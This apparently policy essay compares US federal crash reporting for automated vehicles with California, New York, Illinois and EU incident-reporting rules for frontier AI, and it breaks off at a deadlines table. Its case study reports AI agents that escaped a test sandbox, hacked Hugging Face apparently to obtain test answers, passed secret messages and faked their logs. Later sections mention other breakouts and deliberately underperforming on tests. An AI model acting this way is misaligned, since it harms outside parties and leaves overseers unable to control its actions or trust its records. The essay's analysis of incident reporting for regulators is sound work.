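# What federal crash reporting for automated driving teaches about incident reporting for frontier AI

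## The federal crash reporting order and the first incident laws for frontier AI

Standing General Order 2021-01 (the Order) comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Since June 2021 it has required car makers, software firms and fleet operators to report certain crashes that happen while a computer is doing some or all of the driving. Several governments have since written similar requirements for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and software agents. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's begin on January 1, 2027. Because the AI laws are so new, the Order can help show how such rules work once companies have to follow them.

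### The crash reporting order

Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA, part of the Department of Transportation, does not approve models before they go on sale, but looks for defects once vehicles are on the road. Manufacturers must recall products found to have a safety defect. This system depends on NHTSA learning about failures, and federal law lets the agency order companies to file reports. NHTSA issued the Order under that power.

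The Order classifies driving software on a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) that runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5. A Level 2 system controls both steering and speed, but the human driver must supervise throughout. Millions of privately owned cars have one. An automated driving system (ADS), which covers Levels 3 to 5, does the whole driving task. At Level 3, a person may stop driving but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi with no one at the wheel, needs no human backup within its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain streets, hours or weather. Level 5 has no such limits.

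NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, also classifies a prototype as an ADS if the finished system is intended to be one, even with a safety driver on board. In its public guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA acknowledges that some companies filed Level 2 systems as ADS and vice versa, and that it was working with them to correct the records.

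The agency wanted reports on ADS and Level 2 systems for different reasons. Developers were already testing ADS prototypes on public roads in 2021, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) lists what might go wrong with them: sensors could misplace or misidentify an object, an algorithm could choose the wrong response, and a software update could change the behavior of a vehicle already in service. Level 2 cars were on sale to the public, and the agency worried about the unusual division of responsibility between car and driver, and about drivers who trust the system too much. US courts had long accepted that a failure caused by foreseeable misuse can amount to a safety defect, so manufacturers as well as drivers could be responsible for overreliance. NHTSA described the timely crash notifications it had received until then as "limited and generally inconsistent across manufacturers".

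NHTSA served the first version of the order on 108 companies on June 29, 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). By May 2026 the number was 106, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The service list includes car makers such as Ford, General Motors and BMW; parts suppliers such as Bosch; chip designers such as NVIDIA and Qualcomm; developers of self-driving trucks and taxis such as Aurora and Motional; and the transit operator MV Transportation. A company may have to report a crash because it built the vehicle, supplied the driving system, or, for an ADS, was operating the vehicle at the time. If several companies are responsible for reporting the same crash, one report is enough unless they have materially different information.

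These companies must report crashes because NHTSA named them in the Order and served it on them. A company it has not served does not have to report under the Order, whatever vehicles it has on the road, although a separate law still requires any manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it. Car owners and independent dealers have no duties under the Order. Naming companies leaves little doubt about who is covered, and NHTSA can cover a start-up with a handful of prototypes as easily as General Motors. The weakness is that NHTSA has to notice a new company before it can serve the Order. The agency expects to add about four companies a year, and it has excused a few whose activities fell outside the Order's scope.

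The order sets out the duties in three numbered requests. All three cover crashes on public roads in the United States in which the system was running, or someone had tried to switch it on, at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The 30 seconds allow for the handover between machine and driver, and for drivers being confused about which is in control. The table summarizes the requests and gives the yearly volumes that NHTSA expects.

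| Request | Systems | Event, in outline | Report due | Expected reports a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | Level 2 and ADS | Crash with a serious result, such as a death or an air bag deployment | Within five days of notice | 3,704 (Level 2) and 2,810 (ADS) |
| No. 2 | ADS only | Lesser crash with property damage | By the 15th of the next month | 2,615 |
| No. 3 | Level 2 and ADS | New information about a crash already reported under No. 1 | By the 15th of the next month | About 445 |

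"Notice" means information about a crash from any source, verified or not, so a customer's complaint or a news story can trigger the reporting deadline. The monthly request covers only ADS because NHTSA believes a system that drives without a human warrants closer oversight. In the 2026 consultation, one commenter asked NHTSA to remove Level 2 systems from the Order. The agency refused, saying Level 2 reports had already informed numerous investigations.

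The reporting doesn't take much work. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours, shared between engineers, a lawyer and a data manager, and that the whole program takes 19,208 hours a year across the industry, down from 31,319 before the latest amendments. The car makers' trade association and the Texas transportation department were among those who raised concerns about the estimates, but NHTSA kept its figures. Even if the true figure were several times higher, reporting would cost little compared with developing a self-driving car.

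NHTSA describes the Order as an early-warning mechanism. Its staff read individual reports and pick out the crashes that deserve a closer look. The agency did not build the program to compare the safety of different companies' cars, and it has declined to add the mileage data that such a comparison would need.

### The state laws and the EU's AI Act

Three American states have adopted incident reporting for frontier AI, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says they follow the same core template. The states use thresholds to determine who must report, rather than a list of named companies, as NHTSA does. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train,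 including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that meets the thresholds acquires the duties without an official having to identify and notify it, but applying the thresholds requires knowing how much computing went into the model, and the developer knows that best. These developers must report any "critical safety incident", broadly a case of grave harm or of lost control over a model.

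California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first. It took effect in January 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Its computing and revenue thresholds are the same as those in New York's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). It may apply to companies outside California, since its text does not limit it to developers based there. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. Developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

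New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment that rewrote it on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at accredited colleges there. The New York State Senate text requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but only large developers face its civil penalties. The requirements to register and publish a safety framework apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though press accounts often describe the whole law as limited to those companies. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). The office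 has already opened registration, and on November 17 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says the act requires large frontier developers to report to both the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. According to Carahsoft, a government technology vendor, the governor signed the act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring an independent auditor to examine each large developer every year from 2028.

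The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. These providers report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Act set the Commission's enforcement powers to begin a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail and gives developers that follow it a recognized way to show that they comply. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, a class that depends mainly on what the AI is used for, such as hiring or medical devices. Their providers report to national market surveillance authorities.

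All three state laws also cover a company's internal use of its own product, which the Order leaves out. Companies do not have to report a crash on a private test track to NHTSA. But large frontier developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, and New York's incident form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. The difference follows from the technology, since a prototype car on a closed track endangers few people, while a capable model can reach outside systems from a developer's own network before any customer has used it.

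Few other countries have gone as far. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), using public information up to August 31, 2026. They found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. John Bailey defends the American approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. NHTSA gave much the same reason for the Order in 2021, noting that driving software was evolving rapidly.

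### What reporting systems are for

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) is the fullest general treatment of the design problem. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven dimensions on which such systems differ: the policy goal; who submits and who receives reports; whether the incidents concern safety, security or rights; whether reports cover hazards, near misses or only actual harm; whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory; whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous; and what the recipient does after receiving a report.

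Most of the argument depends on the reporting system's goal. A system can aim at learning, so that an industry avoids repeating its failures, or at accountability, so that those responsible have to correct their failures or face penalties. Wei and Heim found that systems seldom achieve both, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. People volunteer their mistakes more readily if they won't be punished, but a regulator that wants to hold a company to account needs to know the company's name and have the power to act.

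Wei and Heim's standard example of a reporting system designed for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects the reports and removes identities. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator may not use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s. The railroad regulator copied the design and also put NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. As an example of reporting for accountability, they cite a study of laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies were more careful when they knew they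 would have to report breaches.

Under this scheme, the Order is clearly an accountability system. Named companies must report to the agency that can investigate them, and a report may lead to a recall. The state AI laws are harder to classify. New York's law makes reporting mandatory and penalizes violations, but it also keeps incident reports out of public records and requires the receiving office to publish anonymized, aggregated findings each year from 2028. Those provisions look more like a system for learning. California also requires reports, but sends them to a disaster agency that has no role in licensing or recalling AI models. Both states are therefore attempting the combination that Wei and Heim found to be rare.

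Automated driving is not one of the nine industries. Wei and Heim discuss NHTSA only in connection with an older dispute over which documents about suspected defects car makers had to hand over. The requirements were unclear, and manufacturers denied that defects existed or gave the agency misleading answers. One company later recalled vehicles for the same problem NHTSA had identified.

The Order belongs with those nine cases, and in some respects it is the closest match for frontier AI. It is a mandatory federal regime for AI products that their makers keep changing through software updates after release, and it has run for more than five years, through three amendments. NHTSA has reviewed thousands of reports and publishes the data every month. The agency has also applied nearly the same rule for serious crashes to two very different situations. Many ADS vehicles belong to fleets whose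 operators record everything the vehicle does. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. A frontier developer can be in either position, depending on whether a model runs on the developer's own servers or on the computers of someone who has downloaded it.

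## What must be reported: observable events and judged thresholds

A company deciding whether the Order requires it to report a crash must answer a few questions, nearly all factual. An AI developer applying SB 53 may have to judge whether a model deceived its makers, or whether an event made a catastrophe more likely. The difference mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into another company's computers. California's emergency office later said the law had not required a report.

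### The Order's test, step by step

The first requirement for a report is a crash, which NHTSA defines as "any physical impact" between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company's vehicle can be involved without touching anything if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's impact. For example, if a robotaxi brakes hard and the driver behind swerves into a parked van and blames the robotaxi, the robotaxi was involved in the crash.

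The crash must also have happened on a public road, with the driving system in use at some point within the 30-second window. In 2026 NHTSA kept the 30-second window, partly because changing it could make new reports hard to compare with old ones.

A five-day report also requires a serious outcome: a death, someone going to a hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a "vulnerable road user" being hit. A vulnerable road user is anyone who isn't in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For an ADS, a tow-away also counts. The air bag deployment or tow-away can involve any vehicle in the crash.

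These outcomes are rough proxies for severity. Some people go to the hospital as a precaution, and an air bag can go off in a crash that hurts nobody. But a police officer, a paramedic and a tow truck driver would nearly always agree on whether these outcomes occurred, without needing to know whether the software was at fault. NHTSA's investigators are responsible for that question, after the report arrives.

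NHTSA says it designed the definition of a crash to be "both broad and objective", so that companies would have fewer "subjective judgment calls" to make. In *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, Marsh (2026), writing as chief executive of Robo Shepherd, objected that the definition is too broad and called "crash" a loaded term that includes many events manufacturers cannot influence, such as another driver hitting a stationary car. The number of reports therefore shouldn't be treated as the number of software failures. The breadth matters less to an agency looking for cases to investigate, which can set aside the irrelevant ones, and NHTSA did not change the definition.

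An allegation is enough to require a report because NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh. If companies could wait until they had verified a crash, the agency would hear about it later, and a company that doubted a customer's story might never report it. As a result, some reports will be incomplete or wrong. NHTSA warns users of its public data that a company must file whether or not it agrees with the information it received.

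### What the 2025 amendment removed

The previous version of the Order, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), covered more. It required companies to report Level 2 crashes that ended in a tow-away, and every ADS crash on a public road, however slight the damage. They also had to report any crash that involved a vulnerable road user, even if no vehicle struck that person, such as a collision allegedly caused by a pedestrian who made someone brake.

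Since June 2025, a tow-away alone no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable, and a vulnerable road user's involvement counts only if a vehicle strikes them. Less serious ADS crashes are reportable only if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, or if the ADS vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road, a robotaxi stops sharply, and the car behind taps its bumper, causing $600 of damage. In 2024 the operator had to report that urgently because a pedestrian was involved, but now it doesn't have to report it at all. If the robotaxi had instead rolled into the car in front, the same $600 of damage would still require a monthly report.

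NHTSA wanted to filter out cases in which another vehicle struck a stationary ADS vehicle. After reviewing thousands of reports, it had concluded that "fender benders" were less likely to produce anything it could act on, and it preferred to spend staff time on severe crashes. It acknowledges that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash while stationary. Companies must still report these crashes if someone is hurt or an air bag deploys, and NHTSA relies on owners' complaints and the press for the rest. Some information will still be lost. For example, a fleet whose cars brake abruptly might often be hit from behind in minor crashes, and that pattern would now be harder to see until one of the crashes was serious.

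The $1,000 threshold also added a small amount of judgment, since the company has to estimate the damage. A repair bill will usually show whether the estimate was reasonable.

NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to confirm each month that they had nothing new to report. When a company now files nothing, the agency can't tell from that alone whether the company had no reportable crashes or failed to report some.

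### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident, or "limbs" of the definition:

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run it.
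- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury."
- A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

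Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

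Deaths and injuries are as observable in AI incidents as in road crashes, but their connection to the model often isn't. If thieves steal a model's weights and someone later dies in an attack planned with the model's help, the developer has to decide whether the theft resulted in the death. The statute doesn't define "loss of control." The deception criterion is the hardest to apply because the developer has to judge what the model was doing, what the evaluation was for, and how much the event changed the chances of a disaster that hasn't happened.

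New York will use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident from January (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026), and the engrossed Illinois bill uses it too (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Both states require less certainty than California before the duty to report begins. In California, the duty begins when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York, it begins when the developer either determines that one has occurred or learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that it has (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same reasonable-belief test in the Illinois act.

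The EU's Code of Practice covers much smaller harms. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to a person's health, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds serious cybersecurity breaches. Serious injury to one person can be enough to require a report. For critical infrastructure, ALLAI describes a duty to report once the developer reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption. Developers still have to judge what is "serious". According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the report must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. Much of the investigation into the cause can therefore happen after the duty to report begins.

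| Rule | Observable elements | Elements that need judgment | What starts the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, serious crashes | Impact, public road, system running within 30 seconds, listed outcome | Whether a vehicle that touched nothing contributed, unless someone alleges it | An allegation |
| Order, lesser ADS crashes | Impact, public road, system running within 30 seconds, which vehicle struck which | Whether damage will exceed $1,000 | An allegation |
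| SB 53, stolen or altered weights | Access to the weights, death or injury | Whether one led to the other | Discovery |
| SB 53, catastrophic harm | Deaths, serious injuries, property damage | Whether the model contributed materially | Discovery |
| SB 53, loss of control | Death or injury | What counts as loss of control, and whether it was the cause | Discovery |
| SB 53, deception | Altered records, disabled monitoring | Deception, purpose of the evaluation, increase in catastrophic risk | Discovery |
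| New York and Illinois | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Reasonable belief |
| EU Code of Practice | Injury, outage, breach, damage | Seriousness, and the model's role | Reasonable suspicion, at least for infrastructure |

California's reporting form adds to the difficulty. A car maker only has to fill in what happened, but an AI developer must give "the reasons the incident qualifies" as a critical safety incident. The developer therefore has to argue that it lost control of its own product, or that the product deceived it or caused a disaster.

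### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models left the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for the answers to the test. They had been told to hack but not to leave the test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. One of the models was already public and another was unreleased. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, reports that the models took about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to the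 test.

Three of SB 53's incident categories are easy to rule out. The weights and loss-of-control categories both require a death or injury, and none of the published accounts mentions one, although the models had plainly escaped OpenAI's control for several days. The catastrophic-harm category comes closer to applying, because the statute's list of dangerous conduct includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and evading the developer's control. But the harm must also be on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and nobody has suggested that it was.

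The remaining category is deception. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an outside inquiry found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique for subverting the developer's monitoring. The law also requires that this happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exception covers tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, and this was a test of hacking skill. News coverage has described the exception more broadly. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes the law as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI could answer that a model told to get past security controls will naturally try to get past its developer's too, but that reads the exception more broadly than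 its wording supports.

The last condition is that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The models attacked a real company, which no one had told them to do, and hid some of their activity. This supports reporting. However, Hugging Face said the techniques were within reach of most skilled human hackers, though the models worked much faster. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this brought a billion-dollar cyberattack materially closer. The case for reporting under this provision was stronger than most of the public discussion suggested, but a developer that preferred not to report also had a respectable argument for that choice.

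On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Some of the evidence most relevant to the deception criterion was not yet public, because the inquiry that found the faked logs did not publish its report until late August. The hearing's background paper had omitted that criterion, describing SB 53 as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

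The office later defended its position to Mission Local, saying that the law was not meant to cover every security breach involving an AI developer. That is true of the text, and there are good reasons not to report every stolen password to a disaster agency. But in this case an AI company's models carried out a cyberattack on someone else, which is much closer to what the legislature had in mind. In its findings in SB 53, the legislature named hacking and loss of control among the dangers of advanced AI.

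Lawmakers were unhappy. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. In July Wiener had told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law but would need more work.

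Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The definition of a critical safety incident is not on that list, so the law schedules no review of it.

On August 21, OpenAI itself proposed strengthening SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The proposal defined these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face incident without requiring anyone to assess catastrophic risk.

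Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a firm that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could create a "moat" by raising costs for smaller competitors. That objection has some force against compulsory monitoring, which needs staff and computing power, but much less against a wider definition of what to report, because SB 53's form consists of a date, a reason, a short description and a note on whether the model was in internal use.

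The legislative session was nearly over, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time. There is no sign that they did. Mission Local's account, written after OpenAI's request, still describes the original rule.

### The same facts under the other laws

New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and they would probably have led to the same argument. Their lower standard of proof would have helped a little, because once OpenAI knew about the faked logs, it would have been hard to deny a reasonable belief that the models had deceived it. But the belief has to be that a *critical safety incident* occurred, which still depends on whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

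New York's original text would have been easier to apply. As reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, it covered a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "critical failure" of technical controls. Both describe the Hugging Face incident well, and neither requires deception or an injury. The developer would still have needed some judgment to decide whether there was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but the text made no exception for evaluations. The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, repealed this version and replaced it with language close to California's. Similar state laws are simpler for developers to follow, but New York's law now has the same gap as California's.

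A developer that had signed the EU Code would probably have had to report the break-in. It happened at a company that many others use to store their models and data, so it looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and that matters more than the size of the damage. The main doubt is whether the duty extends to a model that is still in testing. That would have been a weak excuse for not reporting, since one of the models was already public.

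The Hugging Face incident was one of several. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems through a misconfigured test environment open to the internet. Meta disclosed a similar breakout. Reuters later linked OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these incidents. California would therefore have learned of at least five intrusions only because companies or journalists chose to publish them.

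### What fixed triggers miss

The Order has gaps too. If a robotaxi stops in front of a fire engine without hitting anything, its operator has no crash to report, even if someone dies because of the delay. In July 2026 NHTSA said there was a "clear pattern" of robotaxis obstructing first responders. It would have learned of that behavior through the Order only when it led to a collision. NHTSA wrote the trigger in 2021, when few driverless cars were on the road, and could hardly have anticipated everything that would go wrong once there were many.

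The Order states that NHTSA will consider information about non-crash incidents and may investigate them. But the agency depends on fire departments, passengers and reporters for that information, as it did before 2021.

Near misses are a larger omission. In 2026 commenters proposed adding them, along with occasions when the automation avoided a crash, but NHTSA refused because of the burden. Unlike an impact, a near miss needs a threshold for how near, and a large fleet may brake sharply many times a day. Companies would either file enormous numbers of reports or make the subjective judgments that the definition of a crash was meant to spare them. The agency also has thousands of crashes a year to learn from, most of them not fatal.

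If AI developers have to report only when people die or the damage reaches $1 billion, the state may receive no reports for years and then learn of a disaster. Most of the incidents available to learn from are near misses, and only the deception clause of SB 53's definition covers them. That clause also requires the most judgment. NHTSA argued in its 2023 order that finding safety defects "should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur", and for cars it could follow that principle by collecting reports of minor collisions. Frontier AI has no such supply of minor incidents, so an AI law needs an equivalent, an event that does limited harm, happens often enough to be informative, and is easy to recognize.

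### Observable triggers for AI

The most obvious candidate is unauthorized access to an outside computer system by a developer's model. It would have covered the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's three cases, and both the victim and the developer can see it, just as both drivers can see a collision. It would produce some trivial reports, such as when an agent logs in to a forgotten test account with a default password. The word "unauthorized" would also cause disputes when a client had hired the developer to test its security and the model went slightly beyond the agreed limits. This trigger would also miss anything that happens inside the developer's own network. OpenAI's proposed wording is close to this trigger, but the word "could" would reintroduce some judgment, because a developer would have to decide what a model's conduct might have led to.

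Regulators could instead require a report whenever a model makes a connection that its test environment is supposed to block. This rule would apply earlier, before any outsider is harmed. KQED describes a separate OpenAI case in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. That would be reportable even if the post was harmless. The rule would also cover simple configuration mistakes and escapes that researchers had asked for. In April an Anthropic researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. Mythos did so, then went beyond the request by finding a way to the wider internet. An exception for requested escapes would have to cover only what the researcher requested. Models already at work for customers often have internet access by design, so a regulator would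 learn little about them from this trigger.

Developers could also be required to report any case in which a model altered, deleted or disabled the logs or monitoring of its own activity without instructions to do so. This rule would keep the factual part of SB 53's deception provision and drop the question of catastrophic risk. Agents delete files for ordinary reasons, such as freeing up disk space, so there would be false alarms, perhaps a great many. The rule would miss a model that left its logs intact but misled its developer in another way, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test.

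The nearest equivalent to a tow-away might be an emergency stop, such as when a developer takes a model offline, cuts off its access or halts a training run for safety reasons. The company's own records would show when it happened, and nobody would have to agree on why the model misbehaved. OpenAI paused the model that posted to GitHub, so that case would count here too. But unlike an air bag deployment, an emergency stop is a choice, and a company might hesitate to pause a model if it then had to report the pause to the regulator. A rule based on emergency stops would also miss a developer that sees warning signs and carries on. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that OpenAI appeared to have done this.

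All four triggers concern things a model does to computers. None would apply if someone used a chatbot's advice to build a weapon, because the conversation might look like any other and the harm might come months later. Under the Order, questions of cause can wait because physical contact and a 30-second window already tie the software to the crash. Nothing comparable ties a model to this kind of misuse, so a law that covers it will need a category that depends on judgment, like the one in SB 53. Car makers have both kinds of duty. They must report crashes that meet the Order's tests, and also any safety defect they find, whether or not there has been a crash.

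## Deadlines, first reports and penalties for late or incomplete ones

A car maker has five days to report a serious crash to NHTSA, and an AI developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California. The real gap is often wider, because the car maker's deadline runs from when it hears of the crash from anyone, while the developer's runs from when it discovers that a critical safety incident has taken place. The developer may investigate a complaint for weeks before it makes that discovery.

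### When the Order's clock starts

NHTSA applies its broad definition of notice to both the crash itself and each outcome that makes a crash serious. Suppose a driver tells a car maker on March 1 that her car hit a fence while its Level 2 system was steering. She mentions no injuries, and the air bags did not deploy, so the company has nothing to report. On March 20 her lawyer writes that a passenger went to the hospital for treatment. The company then has five days from March 20 to report the crash, even if it doubts the lawyer.

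Asking NHTSA how to fill in the form does not extend the deadline. A company that lacks some of the information on the due date must file what it has and explain what is missing.

In the 2026 consultation, some commenters wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA refused because it wants to receive reports before owners repair or scrap damaged cars and witnesses forget details. It accepts allegations for the same reason.

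### From one day to five

In 2021, NHTSA gave companies one day, including weekends and holidays, to report a serious crash. They also had to file an updated report on the tenth day, whether or not anything had changed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), the car makers' trade association, called one day too strict and proposed a single report within five days.

*NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes a new five-day deadline for less serious crashes, which took effect in May 2023. According to the law firm Buchalter, NHTSA intended it for crashes in which the only serious outcome was an air bag deployment or a tow-away, and wanted just one report on each. The one-day deadline still applied to crashes that involved a death, hospital treatment or a vulnerable road user.

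Since June 2025, all serious crashes have had the same reporting deadline of five calendar days, and the compulsory tenth-day update is gone. Companies now have to update a report only if they learn something materially new about certain items, such as the severity of the injuries or the car's movements before the crash, and they have until the 15th of the following month to do so. A company that gets notice of a crash on March 1, reports it on March 6 and learns an important fact on March 7 can therefore wait until April 15 to pass it on. Under the 2021 rule, NHTSA would have received that fact by March 11, in the tenth-day update.

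That loss is real but probably rare. NHTSA expects companies to update only 9% of their five-day reports on Level 2 crashes and 4% of those on ADS crashes, so most tenth-day updates would have repeated the first report. The longer deadline also gives engineers time to look at the vehicle's data before they write anything.

The association asked for more time again in 2026, proposing a deadline of five business days, which would usually mean seven calendar days (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2026). NHTSA refused, noting that it had already ended the one-day report and that companies can file early if they don't want to work on a weekend.

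### What the reports cost

The estimate of 19,208 hours a year covers 9,574 reports and updates, at about two hours each. NHTSA estimates that an hour's work costs $126.29 on average, so the program should cost the industry about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 per company. A large car maker will pay far more, and a start-up with a few prototypes will pay almost nothing.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation disputes these figures, saying its members must review every crash they hear about, including the many that turn out not to be reportable, and keep watching the ambiguous ones in case a new detail changes whether they must be reported. Under a separate early-warning regulation, NHTSA received about 18,000 claims and notices of injury, death and property damage a year from 2018 to 2022. The association also expects the work to grow. Level 2 features came in just over a quarter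 of model year 2021 vehicles, and by model year 2025 one common type was available in about half.

NHTSA's estimate leaves out this screening, as the association says. If each of those 18,000 claims took two hours to review at the same hourly cost, screening would add about $4.5 million a year, for a total of about $7 million. Americans buy nearly 16 million new vehicles a year, so the Order would cost less than 50 cents per vehicle. The true figure may be higher, since the Order defines notice more broadly than the definition behind the 18,000 claims. Robotaxi companies can't spread the cost over millions of sales, but NHTSA expects that they normally monitor all their crashes anyway.

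An AI developer would write far fewer reports, and California's four-item form might take less than two hours. Most of the work would be deciding whether an event qualifies, so a more factual trigger would save more work than a later deadline.

### The deadlines for AI incidents

| Rule | What starts the clock | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Order, serious crashes | Notice of an alleged crash with a listed outcome | 5 calendar days |
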